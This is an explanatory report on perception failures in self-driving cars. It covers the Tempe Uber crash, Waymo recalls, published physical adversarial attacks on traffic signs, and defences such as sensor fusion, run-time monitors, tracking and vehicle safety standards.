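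None of these estimates works for new kinds of attack, because attackers do not choose their methods at random from a fixed collection. A team could have tested image classifiers for years before 2021 without finding one that a handwritten word could mislead. That record would not have helped the team predict that handwritten words would mislead CLIP, because the earlier classifiers could not read.

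## What failures in deployed systems show

Most self-driving failures that investigators have documented involved neither an outlier class nor an attacker. The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A test system built by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), was controlling the car, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out how the system labelled the woman from moment to moment.

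### The labels in the Tempe crash

The ATG system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicyclist, or as "other" if it could not assign one of those classes, so it was not strictly a closed-set classifier.

The system predicted an object's path using its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system gave a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving with traffic along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but if it kept labelling her a pedestrian, it could use her measured speed to predict that she would cross.

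Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so a new label could make a walking person look stationary. The NTSB timeline shows this happening repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
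| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Up to 1.5 seconds before impact, the system never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane. When it treated her as stationary, she seemed to be no obstacle because she was outside the lane. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to estimate her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it, because that was the goal it assigned to those labels. At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

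At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency, which ATG had defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then did not brake for one second. ATG had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

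The car could have stopped in time if the system had made a correct prediction a few seconds earlier. From 44 mph, a car needs about 41 metres to stop if it increases its braking at the permitted rate, up to the permitted maximum. Without braking, it covers that distance in about 2.1 seconds. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so the system had about 3.5 seconds to begin an ordinary stop.

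The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed ATG's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. The system's errors created an emergency that only the operator could resolve, but they do not alone explain the death.

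ATG later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the same crash, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. This shows that ATG had fixed this case, but gives little evidence about other situations the design had omitted.

### A familiar class in an omitted situation

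The NTSB attributed the failure to where the woman was crossing, although a person pushing a bicycle may also be harder to recognise than a person walking alone. It wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". She did not belong to an outlier class, since "pedestrian" was on the list of labels, and nobody had altered the scene to cause an error.

ATG's engineers presumably knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. The crossing was a known unknown if the designers' account of what can occur includes everything they would have mentioned when asked, but an unknown unknown if it includes only the written design and the tests based on it. The written design is the better basis for safety work, because engineers' unwritten knowledge doesn't lead to tests. "Pedestrian crossing between junctions at night" is specific enough to test with a dummy on a closed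 track.

The omission was partial, since the system could predict such a crossing for someone it consistently labelled a pedestrian. The designers may have thought this was enough, but it made the path prediction depend on a stable label, which the system failed to produce.

A better outlier detector would probably not have helped, because the system had already labelled the woman "other" 5.2 seconds before impact and returned to that label several times. The danger was that it treated objects with that label as stationary. It would have been safer to keep her earlier positions and allow for the possibility that she would continue in the same direction.

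Familiarity with the road did not help either. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test sites. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. The test car had hit something in only two, once a bent bollard that leaned into its lane and once a parked car, when the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. An engineer predicting the next serious crash from that list would have had little reason to expect it to involve a pedestrian.

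### Recalls of driverless cars

Later evidence comes mainly from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. When Waymo decides that its software has a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The table covers six of these recalls. The last column is an interpretation, because the reports don't use these categories.

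| Recall | Cars | What happened | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Familiar class in an unfamiliar arrangement |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole while pulling over | Familiar class, with a wrong estimate of the danger |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Possibly an outlier class |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for school buses, then moved off too early | Prediction and planning |
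| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car detected floodwater, slowed and kept going | Planning |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Recognition, planning or both |

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup was at an angle to the tow truck and stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's software wrongly predicted how it would move. Pickups and tow trucks are ordinary vehicles, so a list of missing classes would not have included this case. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat an error whenever they meet the same scene, whereas human drivers differ in what they overlook.

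According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the May 2024 collision with the pole required four conditions at once: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge in front of it, the perception system gave it a low "damage score", it lay in the car's intended path, and no other object nearby would have made the car steer away. The report does not define the damage score, which is presumably an estimate of the harm a collision with the object would do. If each condition held for one pole in 20, independently of the others, all four would hold for one pole in 160,000.

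A blog commentary, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the problem arose from the combination of pulling over and a pole in a supposedly safe area. But it also asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road tests. The objection is fair because engineers can check the scores of common objects one by one without imagining the whole scene.

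Chains and gates come closest to an outlier class, since a thin chain across a driveway looks unlike most things on a road. Even here the evidence is incomplete, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two. The report refers to 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo says it had identified such barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began investigating. The barriers were therefore a known unknown by then, and cars kept hitting them while the company worked on the software.

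The school-bus recall shows how an update can create a failure. US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users in August 2025. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to this behaviour. A detector of unfamiliar objects would not have caught the problem, because school buses were an anticipated class and the cars had often recognised that they should stop.

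The repair may also have been incomplete. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. According to a letter NHTSA sent the company, the incident that first led it to investigate involved a car that had come out of a side street to the right of the bus. The situation designers call "stopped school bus" can thus include several distinct driving problems.

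In the flood case, too, the software detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road in April 2026 and continued at reduced speed. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather in which such flooding was likely, so that the software would not have to handle it.

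According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. On one day in May 2026, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo updated its fleet in June, but in November, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, it stopped driving on freeways and announced another recall for closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

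Waymo announced a second recall the same day, over a failure similar to the one in Tempe. A car had stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a motoring site's summary of the filing, passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car moved forward into a collision. In Tempe, the ATG system had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed. Waymo's software apparently stopped acting on the officer's signal when the officer was no longer in view. In both cases, the sensors had picked up the important information a few seconds earlier.

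These recalls can't show how common each fault is. They come from one company, which wrote the reports, and they cover only defects that led to a recall. The reports also omit the labels and confidence scores, so a phrase such as "failing to recognize" could describe a confident error on an unfamiliar object. Even so, only the chains and gates look like a possible outlier class. A team that worked only on detecting missing classes would have left most of the other faults unaddressed.

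### Altered road signs

None of these reports mentions an attacker, so the evidence on physical attacks comes from researchers who attacked real signs and cars. In the best-known early experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

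A pattern computed for a single photograph usually fails when the camera moves. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for one pattern that worked on average across pictures taken from different distances and angles. They confined the changes to a few patches of the sign and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce. The result looked like ordinary graffiti. The classifier gave the attackers' chosen label to every image in the laboratory test and to 84.8% of the tested video frames filmed from a moving car.

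The target was a research classifier, and the attackers had full access to it. It only had to name a sign, whereas a production car has to find the sign in a street scene and track it over many frames. The experiment showed that a computed pattern can still work after printing and from different viewpoints, but it did not show that a production car would drive through the junction.

Some production systems have failed on much simpler changes. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in an older Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. The researchers had arrived at this change after experimenting with computed patterns.

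In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented a broader test of commercial systems, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale to the public. Some attacks hid a sign, and others made the system report a sign that was not there. An attack could work every time against certain functions of certain systems, but success on one system often did not carry over to another, and overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested.

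Wang and colleagues identified a probable reason, which they call spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it keeps it in memory until the car has passed the sign's location, even if the camera stops recognising it. To hide a stop sign, an attack must therefore prevent recognition throughout the approach.

Suppose that a car takes 30 usable frames of a sign as it approaches, and that stickers hide the sign from the car's classifier in 85% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 30 would be 0.85^30, or about 0.8%. An experimenter who counted frames would report a success rate of 85%, although the car would almost always recognise the sign in at least one frame. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so the stickers tend to work on all of them or none. The true chance would therefore be higher than 0.8%, but could still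 be far below 85%.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. If a fake pattern fools the system in 5% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 independent frames is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. The system may then store a sign that never existed. A designer could require several recognitions before the system stores a sign. This would make it harder to create false signs, but also easier to hide real ones.

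Wang and colleagues built this memory into new measures of success, re-examined earlier attacks with them, and found that some of the original conclusions did not hold. Robust accuracy on single images is therefore of little use for judging a sign-recognition system unless we also know how the system combines images over time.

### What real attackers do

The trials above show what researchers can do when they set out to fool a system. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that other attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against computed perturbations.

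One of their case studies concerned phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector used machine learning to check whether web pages looked like those of well-known brands. Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that the detector had trouble classifying and found tricks such as blurred, cropped or partly covered logos. A person can make these changes with ordinary image-editing software, without knowing the detector's weights. Spammers used similar methods in 2004 and 2005, when they changed words and added noise to pictures.

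To compute an attack, an attacker needs a copy of the system or a good substitute, some expertise, and a way to get the altered input in front of the target. Laboratory papers often leave out these requirements. If a blurred logo already works, the attacker has no reason to do the extra work. However, the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because an altered image does not show how it was made. An attacker who used gradients to decide which part of a logo to cover might produce an image that looks like the result of simple editing.

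From 2018, two people in China made videos of faces from photographs and used modified phones to feed them into the face-recognition check of a government tax system. They collected about $77 million through false invoices. The videos were adversarial inputs because the pair chose them to cause an error, but they imitated familiar faces instead of adding a small perturbation. MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, includes the fraud in ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems. Many other entries describe exercises by researchers, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of criminal attacks.

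People have also interfered deliberately with self-driving cars. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet, and the cars stayed where they were until someone removed it. The tactic relied on the car's cautious response to an obstruction and did not require the car to mistake the cone for something else. In two of the 37 earlier ATG incidents that the NTSB listed, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped test car.

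Surveys suggest that companies might not notice subtler attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, combines earlier reports with new ones but lists only 32 security incidents involving AI, many of which resulted from neglect of ordinary security practice. Thirty-two incidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and companies have reasons not to publicise successful attacks.

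### No known crash from an attack on perception

There appears to be no public case in which investigators have traced a road crash to a deliberate attack on a car's perception. The unintentional failures described above include a death and at least 20 collisions. A team deciding what to repair first therefore has a strong reason to begin with ordinary traffic situations that the system handles badly.

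If investigators would recognise an attack, the absence of attacks from crash reports limits how common they can be. The first three Waymo recalls in the table account for 19 collisions, and no attacker appears in any of them. If these were a random sample of collisions, attacks could still cause up to about 15% of all collisions, at the 95% confidence level. The sample is not random, because the recalls concern software faults, and a collision caused by a tampered sign might not have led to a recall.

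Whether investigators would recognise an attack depends on what the car records. In Tempe they had sensor data, video and the label the system assigned at almost every moment. If a sticker had confused the system, they could have looked for it in the images and tested it afterwards. With only a log that read "speed limit 45", they would not know whether the error came from a sticker, dirt, glare or a weakness in the classifier. Eykholt's stickers resembled graffiti, and an attacker could remove them before anyone examined the sign.

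Failed attempts are even less visible. If a sticker makes a car display the wrong limit for two seconds and the driver ignores it, or if the car remembers the correct sign and never reacts, there is no crash to investigate and probably no report. Crash records therefore give some evidence of how often attacks cause serious harm, but almost none of how often people attempt them. Accidental failures are under-reported too, since a driverless car that mislabels an unfamiliar object and misses it by a metre may leave no public record.

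Past failure rates also predict attacks less reliably than accidents. The number of cars covered by Waymo's recalls rose from 444 in February 2024 to 3,871 in July 2026. If conditions stay the same, an accidental fault that occurs once per million miles should occur about nine times as often in a fleet that drives nine times as far. Attacks need not increase in proportion, because a larger fleet gives an attacker more targets with the same weakness, and a single published method could make a rare attack common.

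Operators could look for attempts to fool the classifier instead of waiting for crashes. If many cars read a sign correctly for months and several then misread it on the same afternoon, operators could have the sign inspected. The cause would usually be dirt, damage or a branch in the way, but inspectors would also find stickers that had not yet caused an accident.

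## Combining the defences in a safety-critical system

When a car's classifier mislabels a kangaroo as a car, other parts of the system can still prevent a collision. Several sensors observe the road, a monitor checks the classifier's output, a tracker follows objects over time, and a planner chooses the speed and path. If these parts can't handle the situation, a fallback stops the car or passes control to a person.

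Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and a kangaroo is standing in its lane, 60 metres ahead. An attacker could instead put a concrete barrier there, covered with a cloth whose printed pattern makes the camera's network report an empty road. A measure that deals with the kangaroo may not deal with the barrier.

### Detecting an obstacle without a label

Lidar can detect the kangaroo without classifying it, because the animal's body reflects the laser light. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a simple safety rule for a mobile robot in a factory, which compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. For a car with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the distance it needs is:

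stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres to stop. It can stop for the kangaroo with about 17 metres to spare. It can also stop for the barrier, because ink on a cloth does not change its shape.

Ferreira and colleagues consider this rule too conservative for a road car, because the right response depends on what the object is. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A car that stopped for everything that reflects a laser might also stop for steam and drifting plastic bags. The rule can also miss hazards such as a thin chain, which reflects little of the laser light, or floodwater, which does not stand up from the road like a solid obstacle.

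A second sensor is also useless if the software ignores it. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do) describes a car whose software gives its cameras priority over its lidar. If the lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed, the car may ignore the detection and drive on.

### Two sensors and one cause

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both would miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of obstacles, which is 100 in a million. But if whatever makes one sensor miss an obstacle always makes the other miss it too, both would miss the same 10,000 in a million, and the second sensor would not reduce the number of missed obstacles.

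Most pairs of sensors fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often assume that a share β of each sensor's failures has a cause that defeats all the sensors at once, and that the other failures are independent. If each of n sensors misses a share p of obstacles, then approximately:

chance that all n miss = β·p + [(1 − β)·p]^n

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two sensors both miss | Three sensors all miss |
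|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

Even if only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the two sensors together miss about eleven times as many obstacles as they would if all failures were independent. Adding a third sensor that shares the common cause then hardly helps, so removing that cause would do more good.

Fog can make a camera and a lidar fail together, because it blurs the camera's picture and scatters the lidar's light. Gaps in training data can also affect both. If engineers train a camera network and a lidar network on recordings from the same drives, both may lack examples of kangaroos. Two different networks that use the same camera give even less protection, because an adversarial input made for one network often fools another.

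Proving that two sensors fail independently also takes a lot of testing. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that two sensors jointly miss no more than 0.01% of obstacles, a team needs about 30,000 test encounters without a joint miss. Testing each sensor on a few hundred obstacles and multiplying the two miss rates takes far fewer tests, but it assumes the sensors fail independently, which the team ought to prove.

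These calculations describe accidental failures. An attacker looks for something that defeats every sensor, so a low β in ordinary driving does not show that a pair of sensors will withstand an attack. The printed cloth fails against the pair because it affects only the camera. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Yulong Cao and colleagues searched for a shape that would avoid detection, instead of a printed pattern. Shape affects both the camera image and the lidar measurements, so one 3D-printed object could go undetected by both. They reported success rates above 90% against software from open-source driving systems. Such an object takes more expertise to design than a printed pattern, so the second sensor still makes an attack harder.

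### Monitoring the classifier

A run-time monitor checks a system in operation and triggers a corrective action if a safety condition fails. Engineers usually keep it simple so that it is reliable. The detectors of unfamiliar inputs described earlier can serve as monitors, but Ferreira and colleagues argue that they should be judged by how many of the classifier's errors they catch, rather than how many unfamiliar inputs. A classifier can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and still make errors on familiar ones.

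The consequences of an error also matter, and they depend on the situation as well as the label. Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp might not change how the car drives, while missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic. Labelling a kangaroo "car" does little harm if the planner brakes for any object in the lane, but it is dangerous if the kangaroo is beside the road and the planner predicts that it will follow a lane.

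A monitor also needs to indicate the kind of problem, because different problems need different responses. If fog has degraded an image, software may be able to remove the haze, or the car can rely more on another sensor. For an unfamiliar class, such as kangaroos, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any response that depends on a better prediction. For altered images of familiar objects, some researchers have tried to recover the correct label by ruling out the one the attack produced.

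A less specific label may be enough. If a network's output is uncertain between "car" and "truck", Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the system could label the object a vehicle. By extension, "large moving obstacle" would be enough for the system to brake for a kangaroo.

Some monitors check whether the outputs are consistent with one another. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that raises an alarm if an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. Others compare the camera network's output with lidar measurements or with a second camera. For the barrier under the cloth, the camera network reports an empty road while the lidar measures a surface 60 metres ahead, and this contradiction is enough to trigger an alarm.

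Such comparisons work best for checking where things are. A distance measurement cannot show whether a sign reads 35 or 85. The car could check the number against a map or other signs on the same road.

The evidence for run-time monitors is still weak. Ferreira and colleagues write that current research does not support definite conclusions about which techniques work. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found unsatisfactory results for several methods that had done well in their original papers. Ferreira and colleagues also mention gradient hiding and defensive distillation as ways to protect a network against attacks, but Carlini and Wagner had defeated defensive distillation by 2017, and attackers can often get around hidden gradients, as the MeanSparse evaluation showed.

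### Tracking the object and choosing a speed

A tracker links detections in successive frames into one object with a position, speed and direction. If it keeps this history when the label changes, it can follow the kangaroo even if the classifier switches between "car" and "pedestrian". The system in the Tempe crash did not keep the history when the label changed.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that small changes between video frames can make a network detect an object only now and then, which makes the object harder to track. Suppose a tracker accepts an object as real once the network has detected it in at least three of five frames. If each frame has an independent 80% chance of a detection, the tracker accepts the object 94% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, as it might be for an unfamiliar animal,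 the tracker accepts it 16% of the time.

The same rule filters out false detections. If a network reports an object that isn't there in 5% of frames, the chance of three such reports in five frames is 0.12%. The rule also means that an attacker must deceive the network repeatedly, from changing distances and angles. But it delays detection. At ten frames a second, the third detection comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and the car travels 4 metres in that time.

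The planner then has to allow for what the object may do next. Treating an unlabelled object as stationary was one of the errors in Tempe, but if the planner assumed that any object might jump into the lane, the car would slow to a crawl for every dustbin. Tracking an object's movement provides some evidence, but a kangaroo that is standing still can suddenly hop into the lane.

Slowing down helps when the planner does not know what an object will do. Reducing the speed by a quarter, from 20 to 15 metres per second, shortens the stopping distance by almost two fifths, from 43.3 to 26.3 metres. The car also records a third more frames over each metre of road, so the classifier has more chances to recognise a familiar object, and an attacker's pattern has to work in more frames.

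### False alarms and attacks that provoke them

A car that brakes whenever its monitor flags an unfamiliar input can endanger the traffic behind it. Suppose the monitor checks the scene ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. With the common threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs, it would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. At 0.01% it would still raise 3.6. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours of driving, the false alarm rate would have to be one in 36 million checks. Successive frames are alike, so the alarms would tend to come in bursts, but a 5% threshold is still unusable for emergency braking.

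Ferreira and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge a monitor both by whether it prevents dangerous states and by how well it keeps the system available, since a monitor that never let a car drive would keep it safe but make it useless.

An attacker can also try to make the classifier reject an input. This can be easier than producing a chosen wrong label, because any sufficiently odd input may work. A person could leave a strange object beside the road or alter a familiar one until it looks unfamiliar. Protesters have stopped driverless taxis with traffic cones, which required no knowledge of the software.

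An attacker can sometimes make a vehicle stop without causing its classifier to reject an input. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues briefly displayed a stop sign within an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla with its driver-assistance system engaged stopped in the road. Stop signs are a familiar class, so a monitor for unfamiliar objects would be unlikely to intervene.

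The rule for combining sensors determines which attacks are easy. The table assumes that each sensor independently misses 1% of obstacles and reports a non-existent obstacle in 0.1% of empty scenes. The last two columns give the number of sensors an attacker must deceive.

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | False alarms | To hide an obstacle | To invent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
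| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors do | 1.99% | 0.0001% | 1 | 2 |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors, a system that makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real obstacle also makes it easier to fake one. A third sensor avoids this trade-off by allowing a majority vote, provided that no single attack deceives two of the sensors.

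The car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. It might slow gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when another confirms it. A false alarm then causes a short delay instead of risking a collision from behind. An attacker can still slow traffic by deceiving one sensor, but has to deceive two to cause an emergency stop. But the car will start braking hard later if one sensor misses a real kangaroo.

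### Fallback and remote help

If the car cannot rely on its perception, it needs a way to continue or stop safely. It can switch from the learned system to a simpler controller, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that this is difficult because the simpler controller also needs to find the road and the traffic, and usually depends on the same kind of perception. In practice, designers often choose between handing control to a human driver and emergency braking. A handover can be hazardous if the driver has little time to react, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

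In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues suggest that a system could ask a person for help with an unfamiliar input. A remote operator would recognise a kangaroo at once, but could not respond in time to prevent the initial emergency. If the operator takes ten seconds to connect, look and answer, a car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres. The car must therefore stop or slow down by itself, and the operator can then decide whether it may drive around the animal.

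Remote help has common causes of failure too. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 500 cars ask for help at once. If 20 operators each take 30 seconds per request, the last car waits 12.5 minutes. An attacker who can provoke many rejections could create the same queue. The operators also depend on a communication link, which ordinary faults can interrupt and attackers can target.

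### Secrecy and repair

Keeping the network's weights and the monitor's thresholds secret slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, because they can buy a car and test it, or search for errors in a substitute network. Secrecy doesn't help with outlier classes such as kangaroos, and it can hide faults from outside researchers who might have reported them.

Repair works better for outlier classes than for attacks. An operator can store the images that a monitor flagged, have people label them, and retrain the network. Ferreira and colleagues recommend this for long-term safety, although they note that a network may forget familiar classes when it learns new ones. Unlike outlier classes, attackers can adapt to a repair, and a software update may protect against one sticker without removing the underlying weakness.

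If flagged images go straight into the training data, an attacker can use the monitor to plant examples there. A person should therefore check where the images came from as well as what they show. Any update also needs a full set of safety tests, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows.

### How ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios

Several road-vehicle standards each cover some of these problems. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, a subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The kangaroo case falls under ISO 21448, because the camera and software are working as built.

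The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Madala and Do summarise its goal as making Area 1 larger and Areas 2 and 3 smaller. If the designers have not considered kangaroos and the car would hit one, the scenario belongs in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 when a test driver reports the problem, and to Area 1 once engineers fix the problem and show that the fix works.

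No one can list the scenarios in Area 3, so engineers have to argue that it is small enough. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor cars in use to check their estimate of that risk and find new risks.

Henne and colleagues write that detecting unfamiliar inputs can reduce the space of unknown unsafe scenarios. For example, a detector can make the car slow down for a kangaroo even if the engineers never anticipated kangaroos. The scenario then moves from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 4 (unknown but not hazardous). It becomes known only if the car records the event and somebody examines the recording.

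"Known" here means known to the engineers. Madala and Do argue that engineers should also consider what is unknown to each network and to the car as a whole. Pedestrians are unknown to a network trained to read signs, but this is harmless if another network in the car detects them. Likewise, the car as a whole may be able to detect and avoid a kangaroo that is unknown to its camera network.

Abrecht and colleagues explain that the standard traces a hazard back to a weakness in the network, which has no effect until a triggering condition exposes it. The network then gives a bad output, which may make the car behave dangerously. For the kangaroo, the weakness is a lack of suitable training examples, the trigger is the animal, and the bad output is the label "car". The danger arises only if the planner then fails to avoid the animal.

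### Standards for attacks and for AI

The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it identify what an attacker might damage, how the attack would proceed, how serious the result would be and how feasible the attack is. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. It has been in force since January 2021, and in the European Union it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, watch for attacks on its vehicles and respond to them. The threats listed in the regulation mostly concern servers, communication links, software updates and the data and code in the car. An attack that uses a sticker on a road sign fits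 this list poorly, because the attacker does not touch the car's electronics.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine-learned components. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Abrecht and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their classification of neural network weaknesses had influenced the preparation of ISO/PAS 8800.

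Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is more explicit about attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It also covers accidental failures, since it mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness. The article does not apply directly to cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but the European Commission must take it into account when writing new rules under those laws. These duties have not yet taken effect, even for the regulated products that the Act covers directly.

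### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the first, from 1958, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement and voted for the rules under the second, from 1998, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

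The rules under the 1958 agreement are not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month, but a UN official quoted by The Korea Herald expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible because the United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the text on 30 July, and the agreement gives them six months to object. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulation, lists the text as UN Regulation 185, covering passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some lighter ones.

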